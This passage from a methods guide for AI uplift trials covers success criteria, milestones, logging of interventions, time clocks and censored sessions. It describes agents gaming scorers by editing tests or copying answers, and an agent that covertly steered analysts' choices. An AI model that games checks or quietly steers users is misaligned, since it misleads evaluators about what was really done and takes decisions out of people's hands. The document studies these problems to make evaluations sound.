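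A reasonable default is to fix the goal, the target system and the time limit in every arm, let participants choose their own methods, and record which ones they use. Participants can also choose among AI tools. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, everyone worked on the same five tasks, and people in the AI arm could switch between models from three companies or use several at once. Results vary more from person to person when people choose their own methods, so the trial may need more participants. Prescribing the method makes sense when the decision concerns a single step, such as whether a safeguard blocks help with one technique. The conclusion should then name that step and make no claim about the rest of the attack.

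## Deciding what counts as completing the task

When participants can choose how to do the task, the trial needs a definition of success that applies to every method. In a chatbot trial, a finished task shows that the participant did it, but in a trial with agents it may show only that the agent did. For example, three novices might hand in the same correct result. One planned the work and corrected the agent twice. Another typed in the assignment and waited. The third submitted whatever was in the folder when the agent stopped, without knowing whether it worked.

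Three novices might each obtain a working result with an AI agent but contribute different amounts to it. A developer deciding on release could reasonably count three successes, since a harmful result does the same damage whoever produced it. An analyst predicting how the three would do on a harder task, where the agent makes more mistakes, would expect their performance to differ widely. Researchers can serve both purposes by scoring the result on its own and separately recording what the participant contributed.

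### Final result or milestones

In 2025, Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a laboratory trial with 153 novices that shows how much the definition of completing a task matters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks stood in for the steps of a longer procedure and came with goals but no instructions. Of the participants, 77 could use large language models (LLMs, the models behind chatbots) and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

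The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the LLM arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) completed them. The researchers had planned for 40.4% and 18.8%, and a separate group of experts and practised forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the LLM arm's success rate to the internet arm's ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

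Each task also had a milestone, an easier intermediate standard that the researchers had preregistered. The LLM arm did better on every milestone but one. But the milestones came late in each task, so they did not capture the progress of anyone who got past the early obstacles and then stalled. The researchers therefore divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and recorded how far each person got. The LLM arm was ahead at 21 of them.

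That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so an early lead tends to reappear at later steps. The researchers' statistical model avoids this problem by using only the furthest step each person reached. It put the probability that LLMs had helped people advance at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This is fair evidence that LLMs helped novices get further, much as they did on the opening questions of RAND's hacking challenges, but it doesn't show that more novices reached the end.

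Completion should remain the main outcome when the result will inform a safety decision, because an attack that is nine tenths complete may do no harm. Milestones are more useful for judging how close participants came, and so how much difference a slightly better model might make. If almost no one in any arm may finish the task, the trial needs milestones from the start, including some early in the task. Researchers should report the share of each arm that reached each milestone, because an average number of steps counts a trivial step the same as a decisive one.

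Agents complicate the choice of milestones because they may skip steps that a person would take, or do several in one command. A milestone should therefore describe the state of the work, not an action. For the novice who wants to combine ten years of sales records, "every record from every file is in the combined table" applies whether she copied the rows by hand or an agent wrote a program to do it. An agent could produce the correct table and still fail the milestone "opened each file and checked the column names."

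People who fail at one stage usually can't attempt the next, which leaves few to compare at the later stages. The Los Alamos pilot had five people in each arm, and by the third day only one person in the control arm and three in the AI arm were still going. All four succeeded that day, so the day's results don't show whether AI helped. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* therefore recommends dividing a task into segments and having staff provide a correct starting point for each, so that participants can attempt a segment even if they failed the one before.

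Testing the task in segments shows where people fail, but not whether anyone could complete the whole task, since a small error in one stage may ruin a later one. Active Site's researchers acknowledge this limit in their trial, where participants never had to do the tasks as one continuous piece of work. A sensible compromise is to let everyone attempt the whole task first and give a fresh start only to those who get stuck. Anything they achieve after that should count towards the segments but not towards completion.

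The threshold for success also needs a justification, which the Los Alamos researchers argue should come from the threat model. If the imagined attacker needs something to work only once, a pass-or-fail result is enough. If the attacker needs a certain quantity, the trial should measure how much of a harmless substitute participants make.

So few people in Active Site's trial passed the first task, which they had to pass to attempt the others, that on the second day the researchers added an easier standard for moving on. After the trial, they lowered the success threshold for another task to a fifth of its original value, because they had supplied too little material for the original to be realistic. They did this before learning who had used LLMs, so they could not have chosen the new threshold to favour one arm. Having staff do the task beforehand with exactly the supplies that participants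 will get should catch most such problems, and a few runs by the agent alone would show whether the threshold is too easy for it.

### Advice errors that looked like hands-on failures

A milestone can also mislead if its definition is too generous. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published a new analysis of one of Active Site's tasks. Participants had to choose the right parts from a list and a suitable method for combining them, then do the work by hand. Making the choices required only a computer, so one would expect a chatbot to help most at that stage.

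Of the 77 people in the LLM arm, 60 requested materials. The original analysis recorded 56 of them as requesting the correct ones, but only 12 succeeded. It looked as if 44 people had chosen the right materials and then failed at the bench, which would make lack of practical skill the main barrier.

When Rodriguez and colleagues examined the requests, they found that many of the 56 had asked for several parts, only some of which were correct. The scoring had therefore given full credit to people who may not have known which parts were right. The researchers then used the participants' laboratory notebooks to find out which parts each person had used in their last attempt. Only 33 had used the right parts, and 29 of those had also used a method that could work.

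| Where the 77 participants ended up | Original coding | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong parts | 4 | 27 |
| Right parts, wrong method | Not separated | 4 |
| Right choices, no success by hand | 44 | 17 |
| Success | 12 | 12 |

Both columns have 12 successes, but the failures are classified differently. Under the original coding, 12 of 56 people (21%) succeeded at the hands-on work, compared with 12 of 29 (41%) under the recoding. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41% as the highest the rate could be, because people who used the wrong parts might have failed by hand anyway. Relying on the last attempt adds some uncertainty, since a person could have tried the right parts earlier, failed at the bench and then switched to the wrong ones.

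The notebooks show what people used but not why they chose it. The evidence linking those choices to the AI systems is the incorrect advice in the chat transcripts. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with poorly written requests. If bad advice stopped many of the novices, a newer chatbot could raise their success rate without teaching them any manual skill. The recoded figures come only from the LLM arm, so they show where its participants failed but don't provide a new estimate of uplift.

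The trial would have revealed the problem earlier if its milestone had required participants to use the right parts and no wrong ones. In a trial with agents, researchers could make the same mistake by counting a task as complete when an agent leaves five versions of a file in a folder and only one of them is correct. Researchers should ask participants to name a single version as their submission and score only that. They should also set separate milestones for making the right choices and for carrying them out, because a better model may improve one long before the other.

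### Tests, experts and participants' claims

When an automatic test exists, it is the safest way to check a result. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the test checks whether the submitted text matches the hidden text. Active Site used instruments and fixed numerical standards for its laboratory tasks. Two coordinators who took no part in the scoring collected the samples and mixed those from the two arms before passing them on, so the people measuring them could not tell which participants had used LLMs.

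Written work needs a human judge if no test can determine whether it is good enough. The judges should write their criteria before the trial, and at least two should score each piece independently so that researchers can publish how often they agreed. Keeping judges unaware of which arm a piece came from takes extra effort, because agents often leave recognisable formatting, file names or comments. Someone outside the judging team can remove these and convert every submission to the same format. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* prefers a measured quantity to an observer's note that the result was "a high yield", and written work should also be measured where possible.

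Participants' own claims are the weakest evidence that a task is complete, particularly when an agent has just told them that it succeeded. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could reply that they didn't know. People who saw AI suggestions, which were deliberately wrong, gave more answers, were only about a third as accurate as people without AI, and were almost twice as confident. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones barely reduced the effect. Real agents are right much of the time, so the experiments exaggerate how often people would be misled. But they show that confidence can rise as accuracy falls, which is enough reason not to count a task as complete just because the participant says so.

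Opinions about how much the AI system helped are not much better. In Active Site's trial, people in the internet arm became more convinced between the second and eighth weeks that LLMs would have helped them, while people who had LLMs became less convinced that the LLMs were helping.

### Whether the novice has to recognise success

In some tasks, success is obvious. A novice trying to break into a test server will know whether they got in. For other tasks, such as writing a plan or an untested program, a novice may have a correct result and be unable to tell it from a wrong one. The threat model should determine whether a correct result the novice can't recognize counts as completing the task. If an attacker would use the result straight away and lose little if it failed, it doesn't matter whether they can tell it is correct. But an attacker who has only one chance, or who must choose among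 several versions, needs to know which result to trust.

Counting a task as complete only when the result is correct and the participant correctly claims success can reward credulity. Suppose there are two groups of 40 novices, and each group's agents produce 24 correct results and 16 wrong ones. Novices in the first group check the work and claim success for 20 of the correct results and 4 of the wrong ones. Novices in the second group believe whatever the agent tells them and always claim success. The careful group would score 50% on this standard and the credulous group 60%.

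Researchers can avoid this by reporting how often participants accepted a wrong result, which would be 25% for the careful group and 100% for the credulous one. Before giving any feedback, they need to ask each participant whether the task is complete and how sure they are, from 0 to 100. Comparing the answers with the test results shows whether participants can judge the agent's work.

Researchers can easily end up judging for participants, without meaning to, whether an attempt has succeeded. Active Site allowed unlimited attempts at each task and, for one task, returned test results within a day. Someone working outside the trial might have no such service. If a real attacker couldn't check their work, participants should submit once and get no results until the end. If a real attacker could check with some difficulty or expense, participants could get a limited number of checks, and researchers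 would log each one.

Checking also takes time that people may not be willing to spend. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Novices given a long agent report during an experimental session will probably skim it. Recording which files they open, and for how long, gives better evidence of checking than asking them afterwards.

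### Success through a flaw in the scoring

Agents sometimes meet a scoring rule without doing the task the rule was supposed to measure. An agent that has to make a program pass a test might edit the test, or find the expected answers in a file and copy them. A novice who can't read the code would see that the test passed and submit the program in good faith.

How researchers score cheating can determine the result. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

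Those runs had no human participants, but the same problem would affect an uplift trial. Suppose that in an agent arm of 40 novices, 18 complete the task as intended, eight pass only because the agent exploited the scorer, and 14 fail. The success rate is 45% if the eight count as failures, 65% if they count as successes, and 56% (18 of 32) if they are dropped. If 10% of the internet arm succeed, the measured uplift is 35, 55 or 46 percentage points, respectively.

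Dropping the eight undoes part of the benefit of random assignment. Few people with only a browser could cheat this way, so the researchers would be removing people almost entirely from one arm. The eight may have had harder versions of the task, or agents that had already failed by honest means, in which case the remaining 32 would be unusually successful. The main analysis should include everyone who was randomly assigned.

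When an agent succeeds by exploiting a flaw in the trial's setup, researchers can decide whether to count the success by asking whether the same action would have achieved the goal if there had been no trial. If an agent gets into a practice server through a weak password that the designers forgot to remove, the attempt should count as a success in a trial that lets participants choose their own route, because real servers have weak passwords too. An attempt in which the agent reads the answer from the scoring program should count as a failure, because no such program exists outside the trial.

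Before they see any results, researchers should write down whether exploiting the scorer counts as completing the task. They should apply the same rule to every arm, since a person with a browser can also find a leaked answer online. The main analysis can treat exploitation as failure, and a second analysis can treat it as success to show how much the conclusion depends on this rule. A reviewer also needs to read the logs of every successful attempt, because a test that an agent has exploited will still report a pass. Running the scorer on a separate machine and including some checks hidden from both the agent and the participant reduces the number of doubtful cases.

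The log should also record whether the participant knew about the exploit. A novice who told the agent to find a shortcut acted differently from one who never noticed that the agent had used one. Neither has completed the task, but if a cash bonus for success might be encouraging novices to ask for shortcuts, the researchers would have to reconsider the bonus.

### Logging and crediting human interventions

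The session log is the main evidence of who did the work. Anthropic's framework for describing sessions with its coding agent records what kind of work is being done, who is doing it and whether it succeeds. An uplift trial needs the same information in finer detail. For every action the participant takes after the opening instruction, the log should contain the time, what the agent was doing, the participant's exact words or edit, and what the agent did next.

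Trials should log each kind of participant action separately. The most common may be approval, where the agent asks permission to run a command and the person clicks yes. Approval doesn't show that the person understood or even read the command. The other kinds are answering the agent's question, adding information, correcting a mistake, interrupting, and doing part of the task by hand. If a log combined these actions, a participant who clicked yes 60 times would look more active than one who corrected one serious error.

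According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of work steps against 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. So a person who gives few approvals may still be supervising, and a person who rarely interrupts may not be able to tell when an interruption is needed. The users in these records chose the tool themselves and mostly write software, so novices in a trial may intervene even less than the new users did.

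Counting interventions still doesn't show whether they helped. One way to find out is to save the state of the agent and its files just before an intervention and run the agent onward many times, with the participant's message and without it. The credit for the message is then

c = p(success with the message) − p(success without the message)

If the agent finishes correctly in nine of ten runs with the message and four of ten without it, c is 0.5. A message that sends the agent in the wrong direction has a negative c. Ten runs of each kind give a very uncertain estimate, with a 95% confidence interval here of roughly 0.14 to 0.86. The method also ignores anything the participant would have said later. It is most useful for a sample of interventions that look decisive, and it needs only computing time because the participants don't have to come back.

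Trials should record help from staff separately. In the Los Alamos pilot, an expert stepped in when volunteers were stuck, sometimes by helping them write another request to the AI system. One of five control participants and three of five with AI finished on the first attempt. After brief guidance for those who were stuck and a second attempt, the totals rose to three in the control group and four with AI. The researchers warned that their help made it hard to judge how difficult the task was for people without AI. An attempt should stop counting as unaided once staff give technical help, but the participant can continue and provide data on later steps.

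### Who made the decisions

A log can show that the participant approved a plan without showing that the participant decided on it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tests the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves, using a design that an uplift trial could borrow.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from associations, to analyse data with Claude Code and recommend what a fictional farming cooperative should do with an advice programme. The analysis required four choices of method, each between two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent made an honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know it had been told to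 favour one.

They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. The share of decisions that the agent settled follows from this figure. Suppose that the agent's preference settles a share d of decisions and has no effect on the rest. Because a coin chose the preference, people agree with it half the time in the decisions it doesn't affect. The rate of agreement f is then d + (1 − d)/2, which gives

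d = 2f − 1 = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72

So the agent's preference determined roughly 72% of the choices. This figure doesn't separate analysts whom the agent persuaded from those who went along without thinking. Following the agent was not a mistake, because both options were defensible. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that analysts who had already stated a preference changed it in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, but in only 6% when it agreed with them.

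The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). By then the analysts had numerical results to compare with a threshold for the programme's success. But the agent's earlier preferences had shaped those results, and in an exploratory analysis those preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A trial that records only who made the last decision could therefore miss most of the agent's influence.

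Asking participants would not have revealed the agent's influence either. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* adds that the agent influenced these people about as much as it influenced those who credited it more than themselves.

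The study has limits that matter for uplift trials. The researchers made the agent's preferences stronger than usual to measure the effect, and they used one task and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that they registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The participants also weren't novices. Novices would plausibly defer at least as much, since they may not realise that there is a choice to make, but the study didn't test that.

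Researchers running an agent trial could use the same coin flip at one or two points where both options lead to success equally often. They would have to confirm this in advance, because otherwise the hidden preference would change the success rate they are trying to measure. They would also owe participants an explanation afterwards. A simpler alternative is to pause the session at those points, before the agent gives its view, and ask participants what they would do, though the question itself may make them think harder.

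### Understanding as a second outcome

A participant who defers to the agent throughout may finish the task and learn nothing. Anthropic ran a trial that separates finishing from learning. It gave 52 mostly junior software engineers a programming task that used a library none of them knew. Some had an AI assistant that could write the code if asked, and the others wrote the code by hand. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

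The engineers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, a statistically significant difference. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not significant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code).

The results varied with how people used the assistant. The four engineers who delegated all the work to it finished fastest, met few or no errors and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had the assistant write the code but then asked it questions about what it had written, and averaged 86%. The groups are too small to show that the questions caused the better scores, and more curious engineers may ask more questions. But the two ways of working would look almost identical in a log that recorded only task results.

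The argument against measuring understanding in a misuse trial is that an attacker can succeed without it. Making understanding a condition of success would reduce measured uplift without reducing the danger. Expecting a quiz can also change behaviour, and Anthropic told its engineers in advance that they would be quizzed.

A short measure of understanding is still worth including as a second outcome. The debugging gap suggests that people who lean on AI may be less able to notice and repair its mistakes, so novices who understand nothing may succeed only while the agent makes few errors. Understanding could also help predict whether someone could repeat the task after losing access to the agent, or go on to a harder one. These predictions need testing, since Anthropic's quiz came straight after the task and its participants already programmed every week. Complete beginners might score close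 to zero in every arm, so the measure would show no difference between arms.

A practical exercise would probably suit novices better than a written quiz. After recording the final result, the researchers can give each participant a finished piece of work with three planted faults and ask them to find the faults, first without the agent and then with it. The unaided score shows what the participant understands, while the aided score shows whether the participant and the agent together can recover from an error, which is closer to the ability a real attacker would need. Participants shouldn't know about the exercise until they have submitted their work.

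### A model scoring sheet

The sheet below is for an invented novice in the agent arm who combined ten years of sales records, a harmless task with five milestones and four choices of method. The main analysis uses only the final result and the route, and the other entries are used to explain its results. The sheets for the other arms are the same, except that a line for the advice participants took from a chatbot or website replaces the agent's actions.

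| Entry | How to score it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | One submission; pass or fail on a hidden test; the scorer doesn't know the arm | Pass |
| Route | Intended, unintended but possible outside the trial, or exploitation of the scorer, which counts as failure in the main analysis | Unintended but possible outside the trial |
| Milestones | Time at which the work reached each state, including states reached early | 5 of 5, the last after 48 minutes |
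| Choices used | Right or wrong in the submitted version; unnecessary wrong parts count as wrong | 4 of 4 right |
| Participant's claim | Complete or not, and confidence from 0 to 100, before any feedback | Complete, 90 |
| Checking | Files opened and time spent reading them | 1 of 6 files, 2 minutes |
| Interventions | Separate counts of approvals, answers, additions, corrections, interruptions and steps done by hand | 14 approvals, 1 answer, 1 correction |
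| Credit for a decisive intervention | Success rate in repeated runs with it, minus the rate without it | Correction: 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 |
| Staff help | Time and exact content; later work no longer counts as unaided | None |
| Source of each choice | Participant's view before the agent's advice, the agent's view and the final choice | Agent 3, participant 1 |
| Understanding | Planted faults found without the agent, then with it; never a condition of success | 1 of 3, then 3 of 3 |

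## Setting session length and counting time

A novice can spend ten minutes giving an agent a task, leave for the afternoon and come back to a finished result. Researchers could record this as ten minutes or five hours, depending on whether they count the novice's working time or the total time elapsed. Time limits are ambiguous in the same way, because an "eight-hour session" could mean eight hours of work by the participant, eight hours of work by the agent, or one day.

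### Four clocks

A session with an agent runs on four clocks:

- Calendar time runs from the start of the task to the submission and includes meals, nights and waiting.
- Active human time is the time a participant spends working, excluding time when only the agent is running.
- Agent running time adds together the hours that each agent ran, so it can exceed calendar time when several run at once.
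- Money covers model fees, rented computers and anything else the participant buys.

Suppose a novice spends an hour setting up three agents, each to try a different approach to a safe exercise. They run side by side for six hours while she does something else. She then spends an hour comparing the results and submits one. Another novice does the same exercise with a chatbot and takes a working day with an hour of breaks. One can estimate the agents' fees from a recent AISI hacking test called Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), a median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, or roughly $11 an hour.

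| Clock | Novice with three agents | Novice with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Active human time | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Time the AI system ran | 18 hours | About half an hour |
| Money | About $200 | A few dollars |

A chatbot runs only while it produces a reply, so its running time and cost are small, and calendar time differs from active time only by the breaks. One number is therefore enough to describe a chatbot session. With agents, the same comparison could support the claim that the novice was no faster, was 3.5 times faster, or spent far more to get the same result, depending on the measure.

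The threat model determines which of these matters most. Calendar time matters if defenders might find and fix the weakness during the attack. Active human time shows how many attacks one person could run, since someone who needs two hours for each could direct four in a working day. Money limits who could afford to try.

The average OpenAI researcher directs agent work equivalent to almost six eight-hour days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year, according to a November 2026 letter from AISI's leadership to the UK prime minister, reported by Inc. Russia (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Novices paying their own bills would spend much less. But if people in the same job at one company differ tenfold, participants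 with unlimited accounts may also differ widely, and a few heavy spenders could account for much of an arm's success. Researchers should cap spending at what the imagined attacker could afford and record what each participant spent.

Active human time is the hardest of the four to measure. Software can log typing, clicks and scrolling, but these logs can miss time spent reading a long report and overcount the time of someone who clicks "yes" every few minutes during a film. A workable rule is to count the gap between two actions as active if it lasts less than five minutes, then repeat the analysis with limits of two and ten minutes to see whether the result changes. Agent transcripts help only partly, because they show when the agent ran and when the person replied, but not what the person was doing in between. At METR, Amy Deng used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from the organisation's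 technical staff to investigate whether transcripts could provide another estimate of productivity gains.

### Why METR's timing broke down

METR learned how much results depend on the way time is counted when it tried to update its first study. That study, with data from February to June 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools (confidence interval 2% to 39%). A second study began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The developers described each task they planned to do, a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it, and they recorded how long it took.

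In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) wrote that they no longer trusted this method. Developers who used agents often worked on something unrelated while they waited, and some said they found it hard to report how long a task had taken. The measurements were unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

The measured speed-up can depend heavily on how developers record their time. In a hypothetical example, a developer starts three agents on three tasks at the same time, gives each task 15 minutes of attention, and has all three finished two hours later. Each task would have taken an hour without AI. If the developer records 15 minutes per task, AI appears to have made the work four times as fast. If they record the two hours that each task was open, AI appears to have made it half as fast. If they divide the two hours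 among the three tasks, each took 40 minutes and the speed-up is 1.5 times. A study that lets participants choose how to record time will average these different measures together.

METR considered the timing problem less severe than the problem of which developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the study lacked the people who expected the most from AI. Many participants also withheld tasks. One described avoiding work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

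Suppose such a developer has six tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and four that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. All ten would take 92 hours without AI and 20 with it, a 4.6-fold speedup. If the developer submits only the first six, the study finds no effect.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove more people away. In its raw estimates, AI changed the time taken by -18% for returning developers (confidence interval -38% to +9%) and by -4% for new ones (-15% to +9%). METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger and treats these figures as very weak evidence of its size. The selection effects do point that way, but the faulty timing could have pushed the estimates in either direction, and METR could not correct for it.

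A trial with novices avoids part of this problem because the researchers set the task, so participants can't withhold tasks they would dislike doing by hand. People can still leave when they learn that they won't get an agent. Researchers should ask volunteers before randomization whether they would accept any arm, pay all arms equally, and report how many people left each arm. METR also considered assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI, but expected this to worsen the loss of participants and make effects harder to detect. Its other ideas included shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and giving everyone the same fixed task.

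### METR's pilot with a fixed task

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reports a pilot of the fixed-task design. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5. All participants had up to eight hours of active human time for the same task, making a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data.)

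The design addresses both problems with the 2025 study. The limit is in active hours, so time a participant spends waiting for the agent doesn't count toward it. Nobody had to agree to work without a capable AI system, because both groups had one.

People working with Fable 5 reached the result that Opus 4.6 achieved after eight hours in about 4.4 hours. The speed-up is the ratio of the two times at equal performance:

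speed-up = 8 / 4.4 ≈ 1.8

Comparing models by time saved is easier for someone outside the field to interpret than comparing final scores. Such a reader can understand 3.6 hours of saved work but may not know whether a script that runs 10% faster matters. Time saved also puts results from different tasks on the same scale, although each task still has its own speed-up.

The ratio can be sensitive to small differences in performance. On an optimisation task, people usually find the big savings early and then work for hours on small ones. Suppose the older model's users cut a script's running time from 100 minutes to 40 in the first four hours and to 38 in the next four. If the newer model's users reached 38 minutes after four hours, the newer model would count as twice as fast, although the groups differed by only two minutes at that point. Researchers who report a speed-up should therefore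 also show both performance curves.

The speed-up of 1.8 applies to one task and counts only active human time. If participants with Fable 5 left their agents running for longer between instructions, the speed-up in calendar time would be smaller. Both groups used AI, so the pilot measured the gain from one model to another, and such step-by-step comparisons can hide a large cumulative change. METR publishes such notes as unpolished updates, with less review than its research posts.

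The pilot was designed to measure uplift for researchers, and its result may not carry over to novices. A person who understands training scripts can tell the agent which part is slow and can reject a change that makes the script faster by breaking it. A novice might contribute little after the opening instruction and so leave most of the eight active hours unused. The design is easy to adapt by replacing the researchers with novices, adding a chatbot or internet arm, and choosing a task that beginners can understand.

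### Choosing the limit

A trial's time limit has to leave time to notice and correct mistakes. Agents sometimes correct their own, but novices need time to notice the ones that remain. In the Los Alamos pilot, volunteers using AI encountered false details about the laboratory equipment that caused substantial confusion. With an agent, such confusion may not arise until the end of a long run, when the novice finds that the result doesn't work. If the session ends there, the trial has tested only the agent's first attempt.

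One way to set the limit is to allow for a failed run and a second one:

limit = setup + 2 × run + checking

Here "run" is the time within which 90% of the agent's successful runs finish when it works alone. With half an hour for setup, two hours for a run and half an hour for checking, the limit would be five hours. The rule is rough, but to apply it the team has to find out how long the agent takes before booking the rooms. A shorter limit also favors participants who submit the first result without checking it, because careful participants may still be reading when time runs out.

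Some tasks don't fit into a day under any such rule. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy test in all 12 attempts, but its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and the median run took about 15 hours, as Engadget reports. An eight-hour limit, like the one in RAND's chatbot trial, would have cut off at least half of the runs and lowered the measured success rate from 100% to 50% or less. The runs also used versions of the model without the public safeguards against cyberattacks, and a product with safeguards might take longer or fail.

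Researchers then have to decide whether agents may run overnight. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an employee of the software company Cognition describes telling Claude Fable 5 to keep working until morning and finding that it had made real progress over eight hours. This is good evidence that people try overnight runs, but because it's a customer story on the vendor's own website, it's weak evidence of how often such runs succeed. A real attacker can also leave an agent running overnight, so forbidding this would understate uplift in any trial about attackers who have more than a day.

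An overnight run gives the agent arm about eight extra hours of work and takes almost none of the participants' time, while the internet arm does no work. This difference is part of the agent's effect, so the result should include it. But participants in the internet arm could use AI at home overnight, and no one is watching the agent. A team that can't guard against both problems should run the agents only during supervised hours and describe the result as a lower limit on the agent's effect. Longer trials, such as the eight-week wet-lab trial, have the same problems every evening.

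The arms also need equal amounts of something, and each candidate favours different behaviour.

| What every arm gets | What the comparison shows | What it encourages in the agent arm |
|---|---|---|
| The same calendar time | What a person can do by a deadline | Running many agents at once |
| The same active human time | What a person can do with a given amount of effort | Delegating, because reading the agent's output uses up the allowance |
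| The same total budget | What a person can do with a given sum of money | Using the agent sparingly |

The budget comparison needs a price for the participant's time. At $20 an hour, the novice with three agents used two hours of her time, worth $40, and $200 in fees. For the same $240, a novice with only the internet could work for 12 hours. An equal budget therefore gives the internet arm more time than a normal session would, and may show that an expensive agent helps less than a patient beginner would expect. Because prices fall quickly, a result based on cost will go out of date sooner than one based on hours.

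For most safety decisions, equal active human time is the best main comparison, because an attacker's own hours are hard to replace and agents let the attacker do more with each one. The trial also needs a calendar deadline and a spending cap, or a participant could leave agents running for a month. If the concern is an attack that defenders would soon discover, equal calendar time is more suitable.

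The team must also say how many agents each person may run. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, which compared 61 machine-learning experts with agents built on 2024 models, used a measure called score@k, the best score from k separate runs. A novice who runs three agents on the same task gets something similar. If each agent succeeds 40% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Elapsed time and the novice's working time barely change, but total agent running time and cost triple. Agents built on the same model tend to fail in the same places, so the real gain would be smaller, and it disappears if the novice can't tell which of the three results is correct.

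### Sessions that end without a result

Some participants will still be working when time runs out, whatever the limit. The researchers know that these people needed more than, say, eight hours, but not how much more. Statisticians call such observations censored.

An average time that leaves out unfinished sessions doesn't reflect the people for whom the task was too hard. *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025), a randomised trial with 36 participants, tested PowerGPT, an AI tool for working out how many people a study needs. Participants had three hours, and the time analysis included only the problems on which they completed both parts. The researchers reported completion rates separately, which partly makes up for the omission. RAND's comparison of finishing times in its chatbot trial had the same weakness.

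Averaging only the times of people who finished can reverse a result. Suppose 2 of 20 novices with the internet finish a task, averaging three hours, and 12 of 20 with an agent finish it, averaging four hours. The internet arm appears faster, although six times as many people finished with the agent.

Leaving out failed attempts also distorts the human times that researchers compare AI systems against. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed METR's estimates of how long a task a model can handle. METR had set each task's length to the average time of successful human attempts. Taking failed attempts into account raised the estimated horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks were harder for people than the successes suggested. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The source is a pseudonymous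 blog post and AI wrote most of its code, but the code is public, so others can check it.

A better method uses the unfinished sessions for as long as they lasted. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which comes from medical research on survival, gives the share of people who have not yet succeeded at time t:

S(t) = product of (1 − d / n) over every time up to t at which someone succeeded

Here d is the number of people who succeed at that time and n is the number still working just before it. Suppose ten novices each have eight hours. Four of them succeed, after two, three, five and seven hours. A power cut ends one person's session after four hours, and the other five are still working at the end. The share who have not succeeded falls to 0.9 after two hours, then to 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 after three. Seven people are still working after the power cut, so the share falls to 0.8 × 6/7 = 0.69 after five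 hours and to 0.69 × 5/6 = 0.57 after seven.

The estimated success rate within eight hours is 43%. Counting the person interrupted by the power cut as a failure would give 40%, and dropping that person would give 44%. These differences are small but would grow with more interruptions. The four people who finished took an average of 4.25 hours. Based on the area under the curve, the ten people would spend an average of 6.4 of the eight hours without having succeeded. This second average is much better for comparing arms because it includes everyone.

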